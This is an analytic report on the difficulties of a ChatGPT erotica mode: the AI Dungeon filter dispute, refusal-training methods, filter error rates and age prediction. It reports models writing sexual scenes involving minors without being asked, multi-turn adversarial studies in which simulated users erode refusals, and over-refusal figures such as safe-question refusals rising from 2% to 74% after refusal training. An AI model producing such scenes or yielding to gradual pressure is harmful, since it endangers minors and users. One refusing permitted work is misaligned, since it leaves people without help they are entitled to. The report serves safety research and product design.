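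The two groups proposed as an explanation that a model may need to have encountered harmful material to recognise and resist it. If so, a model trained on erotica with all forbidden material removed might be worse at noticing when a story has become forbidden. The idea is unproven, and no responsible developer would keep sexual content involving minors in its data to test it. Written guidance and labelled descriptions of borderline cases might teach a model to recognise forbidden content instead.

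Users can also supply what the training data lacks. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models 1,000 questions about biological threats, each with a scientific abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well, although they had done poorly without the abstracts. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, stopped the models from using the abstracts, but it failed when the researchers combined the abstracts with fine-tuning. In fiction, supplying the missing information requires no specialist source, since any user can describe the characters and how they are related.

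Filtering is still worthwhile because it addresses a different failure. Thorn points out that removing abuse material makes a model less likely to reproduce specific training data, or to generate such material when given an innocent request. Recombination mostly matters when a user steers the model towards a forbidden scene. Both kinds of failure have been reported in AI Dungeon.

### The AI Dungeon case

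Nick Walton, a student at Brigham Young University, created AI Dungeon in 2019. Players typed whatever they wanted their character to do, and a language model continued the story. The version that became popular that December used OpenAI's GPT-2, which Walton had fine-tuned on the ChooseYourStory collection. The game had 100,000 players within a week and a million by February 2020. Walton and his brother founded a company, Latitude, to run it. In mid-2020 Latitude gave paying subscribers access to GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model.

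Sexual stories soon became a large part of the game. Utah Business, a regional magazine, reported that its writer had turned off the game's safe mode, set out to play a princess rescuing her kingdom, and quickly received something extremely graphic. Walton told the magazine in February 2021 that Latitude hadn't expected this. Walton said that traditional games start with nothing, while with AI "you start out with everything possible" and have to work out how to add constraints.

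In early 2021, the game was found to be producing stories about the sexual exploitation of children. According to Latitude's account in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, the company became aware that players were publishing such stories and started discussions with OpenAI. *Wired*, as quoted in Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, reported that a new monitoring system had revealed the problem and that OpenAI demanded immediate action.

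OpenAI changed its content policy to forbid such stories. Latitude said it could either adopt OpenAI's filters, which also blocked ordinary sex and fantasy violence, or build its own in a very short time. It chose to build its own and began testing the filter on 26 April 2021 without telling players. The filter targeted sexual or suggestive content involving minors, including fantasy characters who appeared to be minors. According to Utah Business, players found that it also affected stories about bestiality.

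The filter flagged harmless text and missed text it should have caught. It reacted to a mention of an eight-year-old laptop, presumably because of the number. In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, a player said the filter flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle after a swear word appeared. When the same player took the role of a mother, the filter blocked her from hugging her children goodbye before work. Other players posted examples of stories that it had wrongly let through.

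Many players were angrier about privacy. Latitude's staff could read private stories that the system flagged, and if the flag seemed right, they might look through the player's other stories too. Walton said this happened in very few cases. The same week, a security researcher revealed flaws that had exposed what players typed, and estimated that about a third of the stories were sexually explicit. One player told Vice they used the game to work through their experience of child sexual abuse. Others feared strangers would read what amounted to a diary.

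The game's rating on Google's app store fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6. A rival called NovelAI attracted more than 6,000 people to its chat server within days, before it had a product.

Some of the forbidden content had come from the model itself. According to Techdirt, players reported that it produced sexual content without prompting. AI Dungeon later acknowledged that community members had found "unsafe data" in the stories Latitude used for fine-tuning. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, but the problem continued. The company then concluded that OpenAI's base model also contained unsafe data. Meanwhile, Latitude's automated system had banned players, some for text the model had written.

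In August 2021 Latitude stopped having staff read private stories and agreed with OpenAI that the game would send requests flagged by OpenAI's filter to one of Latitude's own models. The player could then continue, though more slowly. Latitude later changed its main AI supplier. According to AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?*, the company no longer moderates unpublished single-player stories but limits what the AI can generate.

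The case resembles the reported problem with adult mode. A company trained a model on fiction that contained forbidden material, and the model still wrote such scenes after the company cleaned the data and retrained it. A filter then blocked innocent stories and missed some forbidden ones. OpenAI had supplied the model and followed the dispute closely, so it had known about these difficulties for more than four years when Altman promised erotica for verified adults.

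Latitude's account is weak evidence about the cause, however. The company published no figures on how much unsafe text it found or how often the model produced forbidden scenes before and after retraining. It also did not explain how it knew that OpenAI's base model, which only OpenAI controlled, contained unsafe data. If Latitude inferred this from the stories the game produced, a model trained on clean data could have produced the same stories through recombination.

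Unlike ChatGPT, GPT-3 in 2020 was essentially a program for continuing text, and OpenAI had not trained it to refuse sexual requests. AI Dungeon therefore shows what can happen when a model has no refusals. It is not evidence about whether relaxing one refusal weakens another, which is a separate difficulty for a retrained ChatGPT.

Filters have improved since 2021, when mentioning a laptop's age could make a filter stop a game, and OpenAI has far more staff and data than Latitude, which had 20 employees. But OpenAI could not have copied Latitude's compromise, which kept players happier by passing flagged requests to a model outside OpenAI's filter. In ChatGPT, OpenAI would have been responsible for whatever either model wrote.

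## Training methods that aim for a finer line

Even a model trained on a perfectly filtered dataset could combine erotica with a forbidden element, so training also has to teach the model which facts make a scene forbidden. OpenAI has published several methods that could help, and other researchers have tested more. Most of the results are about subjects such as crime and political persuasion, so they are only a rough guide to how the methods would work on erotica.

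### Paired examples

Each training pair consists of two requests that differ only in one decisive fact, such as whether two characters are related. The developer trains the model to answer one and decline the other. Because the setting, the explicitness and nearly all the wording are the same, the model can get both right only by using the fact that differs.

The toy model of refusal shows why a developer needs to train on both permitted and forbidden requests. After training on permitted erotica alone, with $w_s=0$, $w_f=1$ and $b=-3$, the model refused 12% of forbidden requests. If the developer then added only forbidden requests paired with refusals, each example would raise all three numbers equally, because all three contribute to the total for a forbidden request. Raising each by 2 would bring refusals of forbidden requests to 98%, but would also raise refusals of permitted erotica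 from 5% to 73%. Training on permitted requests as well would lower $w_s$ and $b$ without affecting $w_f$. With equal numbers of both, the model would refuse only about 2% of permitted erotica by the time it refused 98% of forbidden requests.

In reinforcement learning, the developer could also reward the model only when it gets both answers in a pair right. A model that refused everything would then receive no reward, whereas it would receive half of the total if each answer were rewarded separately.

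In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of political requests. They wanted Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, to refuse propaganda and targeted persuasion but still answer factual questions about the same election. They trained it to imitate refusals when a request was harmful and penalised it for drifting from its original answers when a request was harmless.

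Training on refusals alone raised the model's refusal rate on harmful political requests from 9.5% to 84.8%, but it also raised the refusal rate on safe questions in XSTest from 2% to 74%. Adding pairs to the training data cut wrongful refusals from 32.9% to 4.2% on 1,539 pairs that the researchers had kept out of training, though correct refusals also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%.

That second change means the model missed 12.3% of harmful requests instead of 8.1%, an increase of about half. Training could include more forbidden examples for the most serious category, but the model would then wrongly refuse more requests close to that category.

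In the same experiment, López-Ávila and colleagues generated refusals by instructing the model to refuse and checking the results with a classifier. The first attempt produced no acceptable refusal for 8,009 requests, about 20% of the total, but repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced that number to 79. Many developers would discard the requests that failed the first time, although these may be the hardest cases and the most useful for training. In a set of sexual requests, they could well be the ones where the detail that makes them forbidden is easiest to miss.

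*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes a way to find the permitted half of a pair by extracting the harmless elements from harmful training requests and building harmless requests around them. This reduced over-refusal with far fewer examples than general-purpose data needed. For adult mode, a developer could take the words "school" and "brother" from forbidden requests and use them in love scenes between unrelated adults.

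A model trained on pairs learns only from the differences they contain, so it could learn a shortcut, such as looking only for a stated age. López-Ávila and colleagues generated their test pairs by the same procedure as their training pairs, though from different requests, so their test might not expose such a shortcut. Each side of a pair also needs a clear answer, and there often isn't one when consent is hesitant.

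### Deliberative alignment

A model trained on pairs still has to work out the rule from examples. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024 for its o-series reasoning models, teaches the model the text of the rule. According to OpenAI, the training has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives this model safety-related requests together with the written policy for the relevant category, and collects the model's reasoning and answers. Another model, which can also read the policy, filters out the bad ones.
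3. It removes the policy from the examples and trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answers from the request alone. The model thereby learns to recall the policy.
4. It uses reinforcement learning, with a reward model that scores answers against the policy.

In OpenAI's main example, a user sends an encoded message asking for an untraceable way to take payments for a porn site so that the police can't find them. According to o1's reasoning, running such a site might be legal, but the request should be refused because the user wants to hide from the police. Adult mode would also need to decide whether to refuse based on facts other than the sexual subject. However, this is only one example, and OpenAI chose it.

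This method would make the rules easier to change, since nobody has to label reasoning or answers by hand. OpenAI could rewrite its policy on erotica and generate new training data from it. It would still have to retrain the model, because the model recalls the policy from its weights instead of reading it for each request.

OpenAI found that o1 resisted manipulation better and refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time. The blog post *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* pointed out that o1 still scored only about 95% on one benchmark, so the method had not fully solved even ordinary refusals in chat. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces remaining unsafe behaviour in such models to the base model, the model before this training. If a base model learned forbidden scenes from bulk text, it could likewise cause failures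 in adult mode.

Fiction poses a further difficulty because the model reasons before it answers but generates a story's details as it writes. It could correctly judge that a request is permitted, begin the scene, and then give a character a forbidden age or relationship that the user never mentioned.

### Safe-completion training

Safe-completion training puts more weight on what the model actually writes. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI built it on top of deliberative alignment. In the first stage, the model learns to choose between answering fully, giving limited help that stays within the policy, and refusing with a suggestion of something else. In the reinforcement-learning stage, two reward models score each answer, and the final reward is the product of their scores:

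$$r=h\cdot s$$

- $h$ is helpfulness, from 0 to 1. An answer can score well by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives.
- $s$ is safety, from 0 to 1. An answer that fully complies with the policy gets 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a borderline or minor violation gets something in between.

Yuan and colleagues compared the method with refusal training in two ways. In a controlled experiment, they trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training, with o3, which had refusal training. Human reviewers judged answers to 2,000 ChatGPT requests about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy:

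| Comparison | Safety training | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled experiment | Safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| Released models (o3) | Refusal | 85% | 32% |
| Released models (GPT-5 Thinking) | Safe completion | 90% | 56% |

In a larger automated test of about 9,000 requests, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers 9 percentage points more often than o3 when the user's intent was unclear and 10 points more often when it was malicious. Its failures were also less serious. Among unsafe answers to biology requests, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

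Only 9.4% of the requests in the automated test were in the "erotic" category, which covered harmful sexual content, while 67% concerned illicit behaviour. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on malicious erotic requests, but the two models differ in many other ways. In the controlled experiment, the larger safety gains were in other categories.

Much of the method's benefit comes from requests that have a useful harmless answer. Someone who asks how car thieves work can get a general overview without instructions. But a milder version may be of little use to an adult who asks for an explicit scene, and some forbidden requests have no acceptable milder version. For example, toning down a sexual scene about a minor doesn't make it permitted.

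Suppose the reward formula is applied to an explicit scene with a helpfulness score of 1 and a non-explicit version with a helpfulness score of 0.6 and a safety score of 1. Under the old rules, the explicit scene has a safety score of 0, so the model learns to write the mild one. If adult mode permits the explicit scene and the reward model scores it as fully safe, its reward rises to 1 and the model learns to write it. But if the story mentions no ages and the reward model gives it a safety score of 0.5, the mild version again earns the higher reward, 0.6 against 0.5. Uncertainty in the safety scores would therefore produce bland writing even when the user asked for something permitted.

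Partial scores could also cause the opposite error. Suppose a polite refusal that offers an alternative has a helpfulness score of 0.4 and a safety score of 1. A scene that mildly violates the policy, with a helpfulness score of 1 and a safety score of 0.5, would get a higher reward. To prevent this, the developer would have to give every violation in a forbidden category a safety score of 0, however mild. OpenAI reported that the faster GPT-5 model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on exploitative sexual content, though it judged the violations to be low in severity. Partial credit for mild violations could cause this pattern, but so could other differences between the models.

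Safe-completion training could still help keep forbidden elements out of permitted erotica, even if its milder answers satisfied few users. A user can ask for a story in innocent words and receive a forbidden scene. Safe-completion training would penalise that scene because its reward is based on the text the model writes. Training that only checked whether the model was right to accept the request would miss the problem.

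### Rules that depend on the user

In adult mode, ChatGPT would have needed to answer the same request differently depending on whether the user was a verified adult. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, already adjusts to the user, but by being stricter with some users. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the model to refuse more requests on dual-use subjects, where the same information can serve legitimate or harmful purposes, when they come from users flagged as potentially high risk.

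OpenAI also built its rules for under-18s into Astra's post-training. When a user is known or predicted to be under 18, the model applies stricter limits to sexual content and should not engage in romantic roleplay. Astra followed these rules better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories tested, including sexual content. The test conversations were deliberately difficult, so the results don't show how often Astra fails in normal use.

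Tightening the rules in response to a signal is probably easier than loosening them, partly because only loosening requires the model to distinguish permitted erotica from forbidden requests. This is an inference, but the toy model illustrates it. In a model that can already separate the categories, with $w_s=0$, $w_f=7$ and $b=-3$, adding 6 to the total for a flagged user raises refusals of permitted erotica from 5% to 95%, and refusals of forbidden requests rise as well. Subtracting 6 from the total in the model as it was before adult mode removes most of its refusals of forbidden requests along with those of permitted erotica.

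If OpenAI mistakes an adult for a minor, the adult gets an unnecessary refusal, but if it mistakes a minor for an adult, the minor gets erotica. Some users will also try to fake a signal that loosens the rules, while few have reason to fake one that tightens them.

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) ran the closest published test of loosening in *Controllable Safety Alignment*. They trained a single model to follow written safety rules that a developer puts in the system message and can change without retraining. A game studio, for example, could allow bloody fights but not severed limbs. End users don't write the rules.

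The researchers built 122,000 training examples by pairing requests with different rules, so that the same request was allowed in some examples and forbidden in others. They ranked candidate answers by giving a small penalty for allowed risky content, a medium one for failing to answer, and a large one for forbidden content. A refusal therefore always ranked above a violation, which the product $h\cdot s$ doesn't guarantee. They first trained the model to imitate the better answers, then to prefer them to the worse ones.

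Zhang and colleagues left sexual content, weapons and drugs out of the training, then tested the models on rules about these subjects. Any answer that doesn't appear in the table was a refusal or otherwise unhelpful:

| Model, with the rules in its system message | Helpful and within the rules | Helpful but against the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to follow changing rules | 42.8% | 8.0% |
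| GPT-4o | 28.7% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o with its refusals removed | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4o, trained to follow changing rules (first stage only) | 50.8% | 16.5% |

Ordinary models mostly kept refusing even when the rules allowed the content, so OpenAI could not have created adult mode just by writing a more permissive system message. Removing GPT-4o's refusals made it much more willing to write the content but poor at following the new limits, although its general ability to follow instructions hardly changed. The special training gave a better balance, but it still raised the share of rule-breaking answers in both models, and a rate of 8% would be far too high for the forbidden categories.

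These figures combine three subjects, and many of the requests came from a collection designed to provoke harmful answers. The models had also never trained on rules about sexual content, whereas OpenAI could have trained on exactly the rules it needed. Adult mode might therefore have done better. But Zhang and colleagues found that models struggled with requests that were only partly allowed, which would include a request for a story with one forbidden element.

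### Separate models and earlier checkpoints

OpenAI used a different approach to loosen refusals about cybersecurity. In April 2026, weeks after it shelved adult mode, it announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a separate version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse fewer requests for legitimate security work. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company first released it only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers because the model was more permissive.

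A separate model for erotica limits the damage from retraining. If training on erotica weakened refusals of other requests, most ChatGPT users would still have the original model. OpenAI could also withdraw the erotic model without changing anything else. ChatGPT already directed users to different models, since GPT-5 had a router that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model.

But the verified adults would still get whatever weaknesses the separate model had, including on subjects unrelated to sex. OpenAI would have to test it as thoroughly as the main model and repeat the work with every new generation. If the router sent it only erotic requests, the router would have to detect those requests and pass on the whole conversation, since the characters' ages might appear only in earlier messages.

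Limiting access works less well for erotica than for cybersecurity. OpenAI can ask a security company to prove who it is and what it does, and can release a permissive model to a few customers first. Age verification shows that a user is old enough to read erotica, but not whether they will ask for forbidden content. Adult mode was also meant for a very large audience.

The separate model could also start from an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from partway through training. A copy from before refusal training would not have learned to avoid sexual content. According to The Next Web, that learned avoidance made retraining harder than expected. OpenAI's account of deliberative alignment implies that such copies existed at least in 2024, because the method's first step produces a helpful model without any safety data.

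The developer would then have to teach every other refusal again, from weapons to self-harm, using rules that permitted erotica from the start. This may be manageable for a company with automated training data, but it could become harder if safety measures enter training earlier. OpenAI describes alignment improvements in GPT-6 Astra that begin with the choice of bulk training text, so an early checkpoint of such a model might already have some of the caution the developer wants to avoid.

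Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that starting from an earlier version of a model might not help much. They applied their method to Meta's finished Llama 3.1 8B and to a version that had only learned to imitate example answers. On subjects left out of training, the finished model gave more answers that were helpful and within the rules (42.8% against 35.7%), but it also broke the rules more often (8.0% against 5.4%). On subjects included in training, it did slightly better on both measures. The comparison is only suggestive, because it covers one small model and the other version was not an actual checkpoint of the finished one.

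### Drift in long conversations

Erotic role-play can continue for hundreds of messages, and each may go only slightly further than the last. A character's hesitation can gradually turn into refusal, for example. A model that only compares each new message with the previous one may not detect that the scene has become forbidden, so it has to check the current scene against the rule every time.

*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) describes users of a role-play chatbot who were surprised or annoyed at how easily it steered conversations into sexual scenes. One user speculated that it had been trained on fan fiction that depicts dubious consent. Complaints about too little sexual content were far more common. A product like adult mode would have to avoid both problems.

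Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionSafe*, tested ten models as AI companions. A second model played the user and tried to draw out one of 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, including sexual misconduct, manipulation and encouragement of self-harm. The companion didn't know it was in a test. The table shows the share of conversations of each length that contained the harmful behaviour:

| Companion model | 1 reply | 3 replies | 5 replies | 7 replies |
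|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 3.5% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5% | 7.0% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9% | 35.1% | 44.1% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 40.5% | 51.3% | 57.9% |
| Average of all ten | 9.8% | 19.7% | 25.1% | 28.1% |

Of the seven-reply conversations that failed, 84% failed only after the first reply, so a test with single requests would have missed most of these failures. The newest models did much better, although even GPT-5.6 Luna failed about four times as often over seven replies as over one.

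The rise doesn't necessarily mean that the models became more likely to fail on later replies, because a longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail. If every reply had an independent 9.8% chance of being harmful, 51% of seven-reply conversations would contain at least one harmful reply, well above the 28% that Liao and colleagues observed. The distinction matters to developers because a constant failure rate per reply and a rising one need different fixes.

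Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured each reply separately. They tested three open models on two harmful requests, one for medical advice and one about weapons, with a copy of the same model playing a persistent user. A classifier judged 85% to 100% of first replies safe, compared with 38% to 61% of sixth replies and 15% to 44% of fifty-first replies. On the weapons request, the share of safe replies from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B fell from 100% to 38%.

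Over the same period, the classifier rated the simulated user's messages as generally safer and the model's replies as less safe. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests and partial concessions remain in the conversation and make further concessions more likely. They caution that a message rated safe may still pursue the harmful aim indirectly. The study used only two requests and one classifier, so it can't show how fast a model would drift in erotic role-play.

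Models also have more trouble using facts that are scattered across a long conversation. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Laban and colleagues in which performance on tasks fell by an average of 39% when the instructions were spread over several messages. In a long story, the facts that determine whether a scene is allowed are spread out in the same way, with a character's age in one message and a family relationship in another.

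An inconsistent boundary makes this worse because the model may respond differently to each new message. *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?* (2025) compared leading models on sexual requests at four levels of explicitness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at every level, while GPT-4o adjusted its answers to the level of the request. At the third level, another model switched unpredictably between explicit answers and flat refusals.

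In *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), 102 people chatted for a week with role-play characters that ran on GPT-4.1, producing 17,305 exchanges. The timing and duration of risky content varied more among participants who began the study with more depression, loneliness or anxiety. The researchers conclude that safeguards need to adapt during the conversation.

One possible remedy acts on the model's activations, in which *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction that corresponds to the model's usual assistant persona. The paper describes how conversations can move the model away from this persona. Capping that movement reduced harmful behaviour when the researchers replayed the same conversations. The technique might be awkward for erotica, however, because a model has to leave its assistant persona to play a convincing lover or villain.

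Training on whole conversations seems a better fit. For each conversation that went wrong, Liao and colleagues found the first harmful reply. They labelled the conversation before that reply as safe and the conversation including it as unsafe. They used these examples to train a classifier, but a developer could also use them to train the chatbot, by rewarding it for continuing the story up to that point and changing course there. The examples would have to be much longer than seven replies, and someone would have to decide where each story crossed the line, which is hardest when the story changes gradually.

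## Filters and age checks around the model

Training can make forbidden scenes rarer, but no method tested so far has eliminated them. Developers therefore add safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers that block forbidden scenes and age checks that keep minors out of adult mode. These safeguards also make mistakes, and their task would have been harder in adult mode than it is in ChatGPT today.

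### The path of a request

OpenAI has described its safeguards in several documents, but not how it would have arranged them for adult mode. The checks start with what the user sends. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) mentions "prompt-level detection" for requests and two tools for uploaded files. Hash matching turns a file into a short code and compares it with the codes of known abuse images, and a classifier from Thorn looks for abuse images that haven't been catalogued. Checking uploads would matter even in a text-only adult mode, because some users have uploaded abuse material during sexual role-play.

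If a request passes these checks, the model answers or refuses, and more classifiers check the answer. OpenAI combines classifiers with human review, according to its *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025).

In the last stage, OpenAI bans users who try to generate sexual content involving minors, including those who ask for fictional stories. If apparent abuse material is involved, it also reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States. If a user makes the attempt through another company's app, OpenAI first notifies that company and gives it a chance to ban the user.

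Each check can catch what the others miss. Suppose an adult asks for a love scene between two colleagues, and the model makes one of them 17. The request was innocent, so only a check on the answer could catch the problem. Now suppose the user said forty messages ago that a character is 17 and has just typed "continue". The request and the new scene may both look acceptable, and a classifier would need the earlier message to detect that the scene is forbidden. OpenAI uses what it calls "context-aware classifiers" but hasn't disclosed how much of a conversation they process.

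### Blocking all erotica or only some

In August 2026 OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.6 Sol that did worse than its predecessor in tests on disallowed sexual content. OpenAI said it applied an additional system-level mitigation "intended to prevent graphic erotic content from reaching users", but did not explain how the mitigation works or how often it fails. OpenAI ran the tests without system-level safeguards, so the scores don't reflect any protection the mitigation adds.

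A filter can cover this sort of weakness fairly well because it only has to recognise graphic erotic text, not determine how old the characters are or whether they consent. It blocks explicit scenes involving minors along with all other explicit scenes.

A blanket filter also makes relatively few serious mistakes. Suppose 1% of 100 million ChatGPT answers are explicit, and a filter catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. It would block 990,000 explicit answers and 99,000 that aren't explicit, so 91% of its blocks would be correct. Many of the wrongly blocked answers would probably be steamy scenes close to the limit, and the user could ask for a milder version.

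Adult mode would have required OpenAI to replace this mitigation, for verified adults, with a filter that blocked only the forbidden categories. The new filter could not rely on explicit vocabulary and would have to detect the same small differences in age, consent or kinship as the model. The content it had to block would also be much rarer.

### How often a filter would be wrong

Suppose the users of adult mode generate ten million erotic turns, where a turn is one message and the model's reply, and 0.1% of them are forbidden. A filter catches 95% of the 10,000 forbidden turns and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It misses 500 forbidden turns and blocks 99,900 permitted ones. Only 9,500 of its 109,400 blocks, or 8.7%, are correct. In general,

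$$\text{share of blocks that are correct}=\frac{p\,r}{p\,r+(1-p)\,f}$$

- $p$ is the share of turns that are forbidden.
- $r$ is the share of forbidden turns that the filter catches.
- $f$ is the share of permitted turns that it wrongly blocks.

These error rates are invented, but the pattern holds whenever forbidden turns are rare. For half the blocks to be correct, $f$ would have to fall from 1% to about 0.095% while the filter still caught 95% of forbidden turns.

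A stricter threshold would catch more forbidden turns but wrongly block more permitted ones. If the filter caught 99% of forbidden turns and wrongly blocked 5% of permitted ones, it would miss 100 forbidden turns and block 499,500 permitted ones. Each extra forbidden turn caught would come with about 1,000 extra wrong blocks. A company might accept that many wrong blocks to catch sexual content involving minors, but choose a looser threshold for incest between adults. It could also make wrong blocks less annoying by having the model automatically rewrite flagged scenes.

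The table shows how the result depends on the model, assuming that users make 10,000 forbidden requests among the ten million turns and that the filter checks whatever the model writes.

| Forbidden requests the model refuses | Forbidden scenes written | Forbidden scenes that reach users | Permitted turns blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 500 | 99,900 | 8.7% |
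| 90% | 1,000 | 50 | 99,900 | 0.9% |
| 99% | 100 | 5 | 99,900 | 0.1% |

Improving the model reduces the number of forbidden scenes that reach users but not the number of permitted turns that the filter blocks. A developer with a very reliable model might therefore loosen the filter, but if the model is unreliable, the filter has to stay strict, and hundreds of forbidden scenes still get through.

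The lower rows understate how many forbidden scenes would reach users because they assume that the filter always catches 95% of those the model writes. The scenes that a good model fails to refuse would mostly be subtle, and the filter would probably miss many of them too. If it caught only half, the last row would show 50 scenes reaching users instead of 5. A filter is most useful when its mistakes differ from the model's, for example when it recognises a plainly stated age that the model fails to apply later in a long role-play.

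Measuring $r$ is difficult because testers need forbidden examples. OpenAI complains that US law forbids testing models with child sexual abuse material, even if it is simulated. The ban would have been less of an obstacle to testing a text filter, since the US definition of such material doesn't cover written stories.

### Classifiers that apply a written policy

An ordinary classifier learns from labelled examples, so a developer who changes the rules has to relabel examples and train it again. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that take the developer's written policy along with the text to be checked, and reason about whether the text breaks the policy. OpenAI based them on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it had trained by rewarding judgements that matched correct human judgements.

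This flexibility would help with adult mode because if labellers found the definition of consent too vague, OpenAI could rewrite it and apply the new version immediately. The same classifier could use one policy for verified adults and another for teenagers. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) provides a set of teen safety policies for developers to use with gpt-oss-safeguard. It was released two days before the FT reported that adult mode was on hold.

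The models' measured accuracy is modest. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two models with four others on three tests. In the first, a model received several policies at once and had to classify each text correctly under every one. The second used moderation examples that OpenAI released in 2022, and the third used ToxicChat, a public collection of user requests to a chatbot.

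| Model | Correct under all policies | 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The larger safeguard model may be right about most individual rules despite its score of 46.3%, because one error under any policy makes the whole answer count as wrong. With ten policies and independent errors, a model that was right 93% of the time on each would score about 48%. But adult mode would also have involved several rules at once, including those on age, consent, kinship and real people.

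The F1 score here combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The score depends on how common violations are in the test. Suppose 30% of the texts in a test break the policy, and a classifier scores 83% on both measures. It then wrongly flags about 7% of the acceptable texts. If it had the same error rates on the ten million erotic turns, of which only 0.1% are forbidden, about 1% of its flags would be correct.

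None of these tests measures erotica separately, so the figures for adult mode could be better or worse. OpenAI also says that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering one for more complex risks. A developer might use gpt-oss-safeguard while the rules are still changing, then train a dedicated classifier once they settle.

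Reasoning about every message is also slow and takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI therefore uses smaller, faster classifiers to select which content Safety Reasoner examines. This could also help with the base-rate problem. Suppose a fast classifier passes on 98% of the 10,000 forbidden turns and 5% of the permitted ones. The slower classifier then examines about 509,000 turns instead of ten million. If it blocks 95% of the forbidden turns it receives and 1% of the permitted ones, the two together block 4,995 permitted turns, and 65% of their blocks are correct. However, they miss 690 forbidden turns, compared with 500 for the single filter.

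That calculation uses an optimistic error rate for the second classifier, because the permitted turns it receives are those that already looked suspicious, such as a love scene in which an adult remembers school. If it wrongly blocked 10% of those instead of 1%, there would be 49,950 wrong blocks, and only 16% of all blocks would be correct.

OpenAI also sometimes runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so the user can read an answer while the check is still running. The company can intervene if the check finds a problem. This avoids a delay, but in adult mode a user might read part of a forbidden scene before it disappeared. For content involving minors, OpenAI would probably have had to hold the text back until the check finished.

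### Reviewing flags and banning users

OpenAI says that its human experts review possible abuse only when a classifier flags it. In adult mode, reviewing the single filter's 109,400 flags at two minutes each would have taken about 3,650 hours. More than nine in ten of those flags would have concerned permitted fantasies that adults had expected to be private. Human review of private fantasies angered AI Dungeon's players in 2021.

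Banning a user would require more evidence than blocking a single turn. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of permitted turns and its errors are independent, a user who generates 100 permitted turns has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. If OpenAI acted only after three flags, the chance of wrongly acting against that user would fall to about 8%. But false flags would cluster, because a user who writes about boarding-school reunions might trigger the same mistake repeatedly, so OpenAI could not safely base a ban on the number of flags alone.

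Account history could still show intent that is unclear from a single message. A person who rewords the same forbidden request twenty times is probably trying to get around the rules, even if each version is ambiguous on its own. A reviewer who sees all twenty can judge this much more easily than a classifier that scores each one separately.

### Age prediction as a second classifier

The age gate is also a classifier, but it sorts accounts instead of text. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals including the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active and usage patterns over time. A later help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user discusses. None of these signals proves a person's age. A student and a night-shift worker may both be active at unusual hours, and a parent may ask for help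 with a child's homework.

ChatGPT applies the teen restrictions, which cover sexual and romantic role-play, if the system estimates that a user is under 18 or if OpenAI isn't confident of the user's age or has incomplete information. An adult given these restrictions can verify their age through Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or a government ID, depending on the country. Persona deletes the image within seven days and gives OpenAI only the result and age-related information such as a date of birth. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once they have verified it.

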